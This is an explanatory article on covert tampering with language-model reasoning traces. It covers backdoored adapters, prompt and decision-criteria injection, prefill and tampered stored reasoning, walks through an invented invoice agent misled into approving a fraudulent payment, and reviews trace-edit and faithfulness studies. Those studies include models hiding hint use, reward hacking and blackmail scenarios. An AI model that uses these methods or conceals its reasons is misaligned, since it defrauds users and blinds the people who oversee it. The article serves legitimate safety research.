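# Covert manipulation of a language model's reasoning steps

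## What is a model's reasoning trace, and what would it mean to tamper with it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, such as a question or an instruction, and continues it piece by piece. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought, and the full chain of thought for one task is the reasoning trace. The answer can draw on the trace, so someone who corrupts the trace may be able to change the answer. Covert manipulation of reasoning steps is an attempt to change the answer in this way while the task, the form of the answer and the visible conversation all look normal.

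### How a model writes

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. Then the computation starts again on the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line:

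S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token.

The text is the only information that passes from one step to the next. The model also computes many internal numbers, called activations, at each step, but it could recompute them from the same text. Systems often cache some of them to save time, and Levy and colleagues note that this cache adds no information beyond the tokens. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word between resets. Earlier work survives only if it is on the board. If a stranger secretly changes a word, the person continues from the changed word, with no memory of the original to compare it with.

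The written steps also let the model do more computation. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot run longer for a harder problem. But the model can write down a partial result and continue from it in the next pass. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer allowed to write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

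Users of earlier models could get this effect by asking for step-by-step work. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the GPT-5.5 period, puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. These models can also reason between tool calls, for instance after a database lookup and before a payment, so an agent's trace may run through the whole job.

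### Roles

Instructions, user messages, web pages and the model's own reasoning all reach the model as one stream of tokens. To keep them apart, developers wrap each stretch in tags that give it a role: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, tool, or the model itself. Roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's published message format ranks system highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. The same format splits the model's messages into an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought and a "final" channel for the person reading.

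*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a tool tag marks outside content that the model should use but never obey, while a reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on. This trust is sensible, since a model that re-argued every earlier step would never finish. It also means that a false sentence does more harm in the reasoning trace than in an email the model reads through a tool.

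### Trace, activations and summary

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean different things, including the trace, which is text, and the activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it produces that text. The activations contain far more information than the text does. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software-security organisation, therefore treats a chain of thought as model output that is not guaranteed to match the internal computation.

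Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each from the ones before it. The program needs the earlier numbers to produce 42, but the list does not show the formula. A second program could work just as well by adding ten to every number it writes and subtracting ten whenever it reads one back. Anyone who read its list literally would be wrong about every entry. A trace could likewise mislead by leaving out steps or by using words in a private sense. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense.

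The third thing is the reasoning summary, which is often all that a customer can see. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and that the newest Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw chain of thought and offers a summary on request. Models with downloadable weights are more open. Under the conventions in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a server returns the raw chain of thought to the developer unless the request excludes it.

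A forged summary would mislead its reader but would not change the answer, because the model that does the reasoning never receives the summary. Tampering with the trace itself can change the answer, and the customer would see only a second model's summary of the altered trace. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary may omit a single altered clause among thousands of tokens.

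### Two stages, four ways in

A reasoning model's behaviour has two stages: first it writes a trace, then it answers with the trace in view. In symbols:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

- x is the input: everything in front of the model before it starts to reason, including instructions and documents.
- r is one possible reasoning trace.
- a is the answer, which for an agent may be an action such as a payment.
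- p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r when given x.
- p(a | x, r) is the probability that it then gives answer a.
- Σ_r adds up the product over every trace the model could have written.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this decomposition, written in different notation. They point out that p(a | x) is not the probability that the same model would give answer a without reasoning. The formula does not specify how much r affects the answer. If p(a | x, r) were the same for every r, tampering with the trace would not affect the answer. Only experiments that edit traces can show how far real models are from that case.

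An attacker has four places to intervene.

The **weights** are the parameters that training sets, and they determine both factors in the formula. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a user who downloads an open-weight model and attaches a third-party adapter, a small file of extra parameters that its maker advertises as an upgrade. The adapter can make corrupt traces likely. If it does so only when a hidden signal is present, it is a reasoning backdoor.

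An attacker can change the input from x to x′ by planting text in a document the model will read. Hidden instructions in that text are a prompt injection. Decision-criteria injection is less conspicuous because the planted text changes the standard of judgement but not the task. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) sets three conditions for attacks of this family: the task instruction stays the same, no planted text directly orders a particular verdict or a different task, and the verdict still differs from the one the model gives on clean input. A filter that looks for a changed goal can therefore miss these attacks.

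Some services allow **prefill**, in which the calling software writes the start of the model's turn and the model continues as if it had written that text. A beta feature of DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* accepts the beginning of both the chain of thought and the answer. Anthropic rejects prefilled turns from Claude 4.6 onwards. The attacker here is whoever controls or has broken into the calling software.

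When an agent stops to wait for a tool, the model needs its earlier reasoning once the result arrives. Providers can give that reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request. An attacker might try to alter the block or return it in the wrong conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that, for its newest models, the company now checks that the context before a returned block is the same as it was originally.

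The first two routes change which traces are likely. The last two skip that stage. If an attacker puts a complete trace r* in place, the sum disappears and the answer follows p(a | x, r*), however unlikely the model was to write r* by itself. A prefill usually fixes only an opening, r₁, after which the model writes the rest, r₂:

p(a | x, r₁) = Σ_r₂ p(r₂ | x, r₁) · p(a | x, r₁, r₂)

So the model may still recover in r₂. But the loop doesn't separately record who wrote each token, so if two streams contain identical tokens in identical positions, the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next.

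In some borderline attacks, a document contains text written in the style of a model's reasoning. That text is part of x in the formula, but the danger is that the model treats it as part of r.

### An invented example: the invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to check invoices. The company tells the agent to approve an invoice that matches a purchase order, and to flag it for a person to check if the supplier's bank details have changed recently. A regular supplier sends an invoice with the right order number and amount, but the account number changed four days ago.

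In a normal run, the agent goes through the order and the amount in its trace, notes the new account number, recalls the instruction and concludes that a person should call the supplier. It then flags the invoice.

Suppose someone alters one step, so that the note about the new account number is followed by a statement that such changes are routine for this supplier. The remaining steps follow logically from the altered one. The agent approves the payment and correctly reports that the invoice matches its purchase order and that the amount is right. Its reply doesn't mention the changed account, so it reads like a reply about an invoice where nothing had changed.

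A example with made-up numbers illustrates how the routes differ. Each possible trace is either cautious, treating the change as a warning, or lax, treating it as routine. The agent approves 1% of the time after a cautious trace and 95% of the time after a lax one. If 3% of its traces are lax, the chance of approval is 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.95, or about 4%. If planted text in the invoice raises the lax share to 60%, the chance of approval rises to about 57%, assuming that the text affects approval only through the trace. Replacing the trace with a lax one raises it to 95%.

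### Who could notice?

Whether manipulation occurs "without visible signs" depends on the observer. The user who sees only the answer gets a courteous, accurate approval. An output filter, a program that scans replies for forbidden content or malformed actions, finds a valid payment in the usual format. The filter could stop this payment by comparing the bank details itself, but that would repeat the agent's check rather than detect the manipulation.

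A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the trace, is more likely to notice the problem, because the sentence that calls the change routine is in plain words and contradicts the instructions. But the monitor cannot tell from that sentence alone whether the model made a mistake or someone else wrote it. A monitor that works from a summary, or from a log the system saved before the edit, may never see the sentence.

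The model is the fourth observer. Its context contains the altered step, and it has no separate memory of the original, so its only evidence of tampering is how well the step fits the surrounding text and the model's usual way of writing.

| Entry point | User who sees only the answer | Output filter | Monitor that reads the trace | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Ordinary approval | Valid payment | Bad step, in the model's own words | It wrote the step; there is no foreign text to find |
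| Input | Ordinary approval, unless the user opens the invoice and spots the planted text | Valid payment | Bad step, and its source if the monitor also reads the invoice | Planted text is in view, under a tool or user tag |
| Prefill | Ordinary approval | Valid payment | Bad step, if the log includes the prefilled part | Foreign text sits where its own belongs |
| Stored reasoning | Ordinary approval | Valid payment | Bad step, or a mismatch with an earlier log | Foreign or misplaced text sits where its own belongs |

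### Integrity and faithfulness

Trace integrity is easy to confuse with faithfulness. A trace has integrity if the model wrote it in this conversation and the text has not been altered since. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer.

The invoice trace can have integrity without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose nobody alters the trace and it cites the changed account number, but the model flagged the invoice because of an odd phrase in the covering email. That trace has integrity but is unfaithful. In the manipulated run, the trace lacks integrity because someone altered the text, but it is faithful because the altered step led the agent to approve the payment.

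Cryptography can help protect the integrity of reasoning, at least when it is stored. It cannot establish faithfulness, and it does not protect against a corrupted adapter or a planted criterion. In both cases the model itself writes the bad step, so the trace passes every check on its origin.

Nwadike and colleagues also propose a practical test of faithfulness, which is to change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. A trace that does well on this test is better evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it is also a better target for tampering, because edits to it are more likely to change the answer.

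## Does changing a reasoning step change the answer?

Researchers measure how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by editing the trace and observing how the model continues. Small models often carry a wrong number through to the answer. Larger reasoning models mostly recover, at least in mathematics, and some of the most striking failures may come from models copying an answer they have just read.

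### The experiment and its baseline

A typical experiment runs like this:

1. The researcher gives a model a problem and saves its trace and answer. Most studies keep only problems that the model solved.
2. The researcher picks a point in the trace, say 30% of the way through.
3. The researcher changes the step at that point, for instance by writing 54 where the model wrote 56.
4. The researcher deletes everything after that step and lets the model continue.
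5. After doing this for many traces, the researcher compares the new answers with the old ones.

In the earlier notation, the researcher changes the opening r₁ and measures how p(a | x, r₁) shifts.

Step 5 needs a comparison group because the model chooses tokens partly at random, so an answer can change without an edit. Suppose 12 of 100 answers change after an edit. The researcher also cuts 100 traces at the same points and lets the model continue without changing the wording, and 3 answers change. The edit then accounts for roughly 9 of the 12 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 2 to 16 points.

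*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step while leaving the later ones in place had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to repetition in long traces, which lets the model get the right answer from other steps. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores its trace. An attacker may have to change every copy of a fact, or cut off the text that follows the edit, to change the answer.

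### Early attacks, and what changed

In late 2024, Peng, Wang and colleagues, in *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs*, considered a company that resells access to a model and secretly supplies the first part of its reasoning. They tested GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The misleading opening had about 60% of the usual number of steps. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, with no worked examples in the prompt, the attack made about 30% of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong and 87% of Mistral 7B's. These rates include any answers that would have changed if the model had been rerun without the attack.

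None of the four was a reasoning model. Models have since grown larger, and developers have trained many of them to reason. Both changes seem to help.

The evidence on size comes mainly from Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked for the rest. Each model received a correct version and a corrupted version, so the correct version served as the baseline. There were 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The most damaging was a wrong result in one equation:

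| Model | Correct after a sound opening | Correct after an opening with a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Averaged over all 13 models, the wrong sum lowered accuracy by 18 points. A change of units halfway through lowered it by about 9, but some problems never specified a unit, so a few answers marked wrong may be correct but given in seconds instead of minutes. The other three corruptions had much smaller effects. Placing a false equation attributed to the problem's author beside the correct one lowered accuracy by 3 points on average, though by 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Missing steps lowered it by 2 points and irrelevant extra steps by less than 1.

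To compare models of different sizes, Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy after a corrupted opening by its accuracy after a clean one. For wrong sums, this ratio rose by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in parameters. For unit changes it rose by only 0.065, and for the other corruptions by about 0.03 or less, mostly because even small models had little trouble with them. The slopes are approximate because the sizes of the closed models are guesses. With 100 problems per condition, differences of two or three points between large models could be due to chance. The newest models in the study were about a year old by December 2026.

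In two completions from the study, one model followed an error and another caught one. In the first problem, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons, and the corrupted opening gives the total as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, when the right answer was 28. In the second, the opening gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated, called the 89 a typo and reached the correct total. The second error is far easier to spot, so the examples aren't a fair comparison of the models.

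Those openings came from a dataset. To see what models do with their own reasoning, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited traces that nine open-weight reasoning models had written themselves. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team used seven edits:

- **Harmless:** a correct next step from another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
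- **Noise:** random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Adversarial:** a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

They made each edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. Across 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, this produced about 2.9 million traces. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

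The models nearly always recovered by that standard. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was the weakest throughout. When the team inserted up to five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models still got more than 99% right.

These figures probably overstate how well the models recover from an altered step. The team kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so that it could attribute any failure to the edit. This is a sensible control, but it limits the test to problems that even the smallest model could solve, and a model that can solve a problem unaided has a good chance of solving it again after someone spoils a step.

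### How a model recovers

Recovery often starts with a short expression of doubt. After the Wikipedia paragraph, one 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the text was about slavery and the Civil War, and went back to its two-digit number. Using a classifier, von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. The share jumped after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

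Doubt was slightly more common in traces that went on to reach the right answer, which suggests that doubt helps but doesn't prove it. The researchers tested this more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. When the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, at the 10% point, the word raised the share of robust problems by about 20 points. After a wrong step it added less than 1 point, perhaps because the share was already too high to rise much. Still, a prompt to recheck seems most useful when the reasoning has gone off topic, which a plausible wrong step doesn't cause.

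The ability to solve the problem again matters more. In another test, a different model finished each trace after it was edited at the 30% point. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, was robust on 97% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model was robust on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65% with its own traces.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the content and introduced no error. It removed most of the hedging. Only about 7% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with about 8%. von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are sensitive to style and that a confident style suppresses self-checking. That fits the data, but the paraphrase changed all the text up to the chosen point, while the other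 edits changed only the last step. Some of the loss may therefore come from the amount of text changed.

Recovery also takes extra tokens, and so more time and money. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote traces between 9% and 32% longer than the originals. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53% to 665%. Paraphrasing shortened the trace by about 60% for three models and by less for four others, but two models wrote traces more than three times as long.

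The results for one of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, show why a baseline is necessary. Its traces grew about fivefold after a wrong step and just as much after a correct step from another model, so the error didn't cause the extra length. Without the correct-step comparison, the growth would have looked like the model recovering from the error.

### Copying a stated answer

A finding from early 2025 seems to contradict all this. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in its results, leaving the steps before them correct. They then showed the altered reasoning to several reasoning models as their own previous thinking.

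In one case the problem was to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The true product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the tampered text had a 9 in place of the last 8. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and got every partial sum right. But at the final addition it wrote the tampered total, which is not the sum of the two numbers above it.

The sample was tiny, consisting of a set of very long additions and multiplications and six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without giving a final answer on three of the word problems, and its score on the other three corresponds to adopting the altered digit every time. Warning it that the earlier thinking might be wrong reduced this to two out of three, and forcing the reply to begin by rejecting the earlier thinking reduced it to none. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered digit with or without a warning, while o3-mini resisted it without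 one.

Models were more likely to notice and correct the altered total when it was far from the true one. When they accepted the altered total, they often reasoned less. DeepSeek-R1 had spent more than a minute on each of the three word problems, but spent less than twenty seconds on each with the tampered text.

Two details limit what we can conclude about reasoning traces. Cui and colleagues put the tampered text in the prompt, labelled as earlier thinking, rather than in the model's own turn. They could also cause the failures to answer with DeepSeek-R1's unaltered reasoning, so those failures had little to do with tampering.

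The main difficulty is that the altered text was the answer, so a model that "follows the trace" may be relying on the reasoning or just copying the last number in the text. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the same problem affects experiments in which researchers corrupt different parts of a worked solution, see which corruption hurts accuracy most, and conclude that the model depends on those steps. Solutions in common benchmarks end with a line that states the answer, so corrupting the last part also corrupts that line.

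The test is to remove the answer line and keep everything else. Corrupting the final third of the standard GSM8K solutions, which include that line, lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 points. Without the line, the same corruption lowered it by only 4. Garcia also reran a well-known 2023 protocol from Lanham and colleagues. With the answer line in place, only the last steps seemed to matter. Without it, no part stood out, and the largest loss, about 6 points, came from corrupting the middle.

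A second experiment crossed sound and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 100% correct | 40% correct |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95% correct | 2% correct |

Both the reasoning steps and the answer line at the end affected the model's answer, but when the two conflicted, the model usually followed the answer line. Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy by only 5 points when the answer line was right, but sound steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong.

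How often it wins depends on the model. Garcia gave several models sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | Gave the wrong answer it had read |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% |

The decline with size is real but less smooth than it looks, because the wording of the wrong answer varied between rows. In a separate run with a plainer final line, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time instead of 100%. When the wrong answer appeared in a header before the question, the same model followed it only 2% of the time. The effect also occurs when a model wrote the steps itself rather than reading someone else's solution. In that case, Qwen 2.5 3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time.

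### Which results survive

The objection is strongest against studies that corrupt a finished solution and then rank its steps by importance. It also applies almost completely to the DeepSeek-R1 result. The behaviour in that result is still real and would still be useful to an attacker, who gets a wrong answer whether the model copies it or derives it. But the result isn't good evidence that the model depends on its intermediate steps.

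In the version of the 2024 attack that produced the figures above, Peng and colleagues put a wrong answer before the misleading steps, so some of the attack's success may come from the model copying that answer.

The recovery results are more convincing because von Recum and colleagues deleted everything after the edit, so no correct final line remained for the model to rely on. This is less true of late edits. A reasoning model has often reached a candidate answer 90% of the way through its trace, which may be one reason late edits do so little harm.

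In the button problem from *Fragile Thoughts*, too, the corrupted text said 54 and the model answered 27, so it must have used the number and not just repeated it. Garcia's test of 60 synthetic problems provides similar evidence. In these problems, the early steps assign quantities to named variables and the last steps never state the answer. Corrupting the early steps lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

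The clearest evidence comes from problems designed so that each edit should lead to one particular new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up names and a question that required two to six lookups in a row. Replacing the name found at the second of five lookups means the remaining three lead to a different final name. The model can't copy that name from the edited step, so it has to carry on from the edit to reach it.

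Qwen3 4B gave the predicted answer after 88% of the text edits. In another test, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step had the other name. The model then gave the predicted answer 77% of the time, compared with about 11% when they put the same activations at a random place. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps in normal operation, perhaps because the model rereads the edited text and adapts to it. The 88% figure is the relevant one for tampering, since an attacker edits text.

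The 88% success rate contrasts sharply with the near-perfect recovery in the mathematics experiments. The format probably explains much of the difference. The lookup task required the model to write one name per step and then the answer, which left it no room to stop and check its work.

### When a plausible error persists

Task difficulty is the best-documented factor. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in solutions that a model had got right, removed everything after it, let the model continue, and counted how often its final answer was wrong. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

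Edits on GSM8K changed numbers, while edits on the other two sets changed words, so Jia and Mu also compared more similar tasks. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category.

The exact rates are uncertain. Human annotators checked a random sample and found that the automatic labels counted too many errors on BIG-Bench Hard. They put the rate there at 24% instead of 44%, and found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks is the same but the differences are smaller. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend with higher rates. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much lower rates, between 3% and 17%, but for that model the researchers edited the worked solution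 that follows the trace, not the trace itself.

This fits the account of recovery above. On an easy problem, the model can produce the right value again regardless of what is written. On a problem near the limit of its ability, the written step is the best information it has. The lookup experiments fit this account less well. Qwen3 4B relied on its steps about equally at every length, while the weaker Qwen3 1.7B relied on them less as the chain grew. Activation edits redirected the 1.7B model's answer 68% of the time with two lookups and 30% with six. A weak model may lose track of a long chain altogether, and then neither the true step nor the false one has much influence.

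The position of the edit also matters. In Jia and Mu's experiments, edits a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way through. An early error has more steps in which to spread, but the model also has more steps in which to catch it, so early edits could have led to either more or fewer wrong answers than late ones.

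Some errors persist because they change how the model interprets the problem. In one *Fragile Thoughts* example, a person does 30 squats and adds 5 more each day. The reasoning had already reached the right answer, 45, before a sentence claimed that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then took the daily increase itself to be growing and answered 60. Because it didn't adopt the false sum, checking its output for the false number would not have revealed the error's effect.

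### Shifts in judgement

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with one right answer, such as sums, which the model can redo and the researcher can mark. Fewer experiments test judgments such as whether an email is suspicious or a risk is acceptable, which often can't be checked in this way.

Some results suggest that models are more vulnerable on everyday questions than on mathematics. The 2024 attack made 51% of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong on multiple-choice commonsense questions, compared with 30% on grade-school mathematics. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5 3B followed a wrong last line 76% of the time on commonsense items and 63% on arithmetic. However, the commonsense questions still have an answer key, and their format differs from that of the mathematics questions. There is also some contrary evidence, since the logic problems on which reasoning models recovered so well included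 some about how people assign causes to events.

*Thought Branches* (2025) comes closer to real decisions. It gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and measures how often the model does so over many runs. Replacing a sentence in the trace with one written by the researchers, or taken from another model or context, changed these rates very little. The sentences from outside sources often didn't fit, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. But when the replacement was an alternative the model itself had generated at the same point, the effect was much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared.

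Experiments with clumsy edits may underestimate the effect of well-fitted ones. This includes the mathematics experiments, where several of the inserted steps were deliberately crude. But fit isn't the only factor, because in the blackmail scenarios, changing sentences about self-preservation had little effect whichever method the researchers used.

In the invoice example, the altered step is a claim that this supplier routinely changes bank accounts. The agent can't check this by recalculating, as it could with a wrong total, but it can still recover by rereading its instructions, which are to flag any recent change. If the company had asked it only to flag invoices that seem suspicious, the altered step might be the only information it had for judging whether this one was.

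## Do reasoning traces show how the model reached its answer?

Editing a trace shows whether the text can change the answer, but not whether an unedited trace gives the real reasons for that answer. Many researchers assume that unedited traces do. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Models often leave out things that changed their answers, but do so much less when they need the written steps to do the task.

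### The hint test

To find out whether a trace omits a cause, a researcher has to know the cause. The hint test solves this by planting one:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the questions where the answer moved to C, because there the hint presumably caused the change.
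4. The researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose traces acknowledge it. If the hint changes 100 of 400 answers and 30 of those traces acknowledge it, the rate is 30%. The other 300 questions don't count because the hint had no effect on the answer for the trace to acknowledge.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They gave models biased prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but they never mentioned the bias in their written explanations. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that because the reasoning stays roughly constant across similar cases while the answer changes, something outside the reasoning must have changed the answer.

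In the same year, Lanham and colleagues, whose protocol Garcia later reran, cut short, corrupted and paraphrased models' reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. Within one model family, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined that result and raised the concern that a model may score low on faithfulness because it can answer the questions correctly without reasoning.

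Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the hint test to two reasoning models from early that year. It used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little, then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

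### Twelve more models, and a problem of measurement

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from the same two sets. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the traces as relying on the hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

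DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second method of scoring the same traces also gave different results. It searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judge models:

| What the hint referred to | Answers moved | Acknowledged, by judge model | Acknowledged, by keywords first |
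|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor row shows why the methods disagree. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half treated the opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention may be enough for someone looking for planted text, but finding out why the model chose C requires the stricter standard. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth when the method changes, although Young argues that the ranking of models is stable under both methods.

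Some of the acknowledgment rates are probably too low because some answers changed by chance. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. It produced 186 changes to the target in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If a similar number of answers changed by chance under each text hint, then the hint had no influence to acknowledge in as many as 186 of the 650 cases in the first row. The rate for the remaining cases would be about 50%, not 35.5%. The same correction raises the rates for the grader and answer-key hints by only about five percentage points.

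Whether models acknowledge a hint still seems to depend on the kind of hint. They acknowledged rule-breaking hints more often than social pressure, perhaps because developers train them to flag ethical problems. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for detecting covert manipulation, because an attacker would rather plant a hint that looks helpful.

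Final answers mentioned the hint far less often than traces did. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found almost no cases where the answer mentioned a hint that the trace left out. Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, and a short reply to such a request wouldn't be expected to list what influenced it. Still, a customer who sees only the reply would not learn about most of the hints.

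### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) before the models had written any reasoning steps. None was a reasoning model, and the four tasks had yes-or-no answers.

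The team recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction in activation space, and the probe predicts "yes" if the activations for a new question point along it.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column of the table below shows the five models' average gain in accuracy from writing out their reasoning.

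| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

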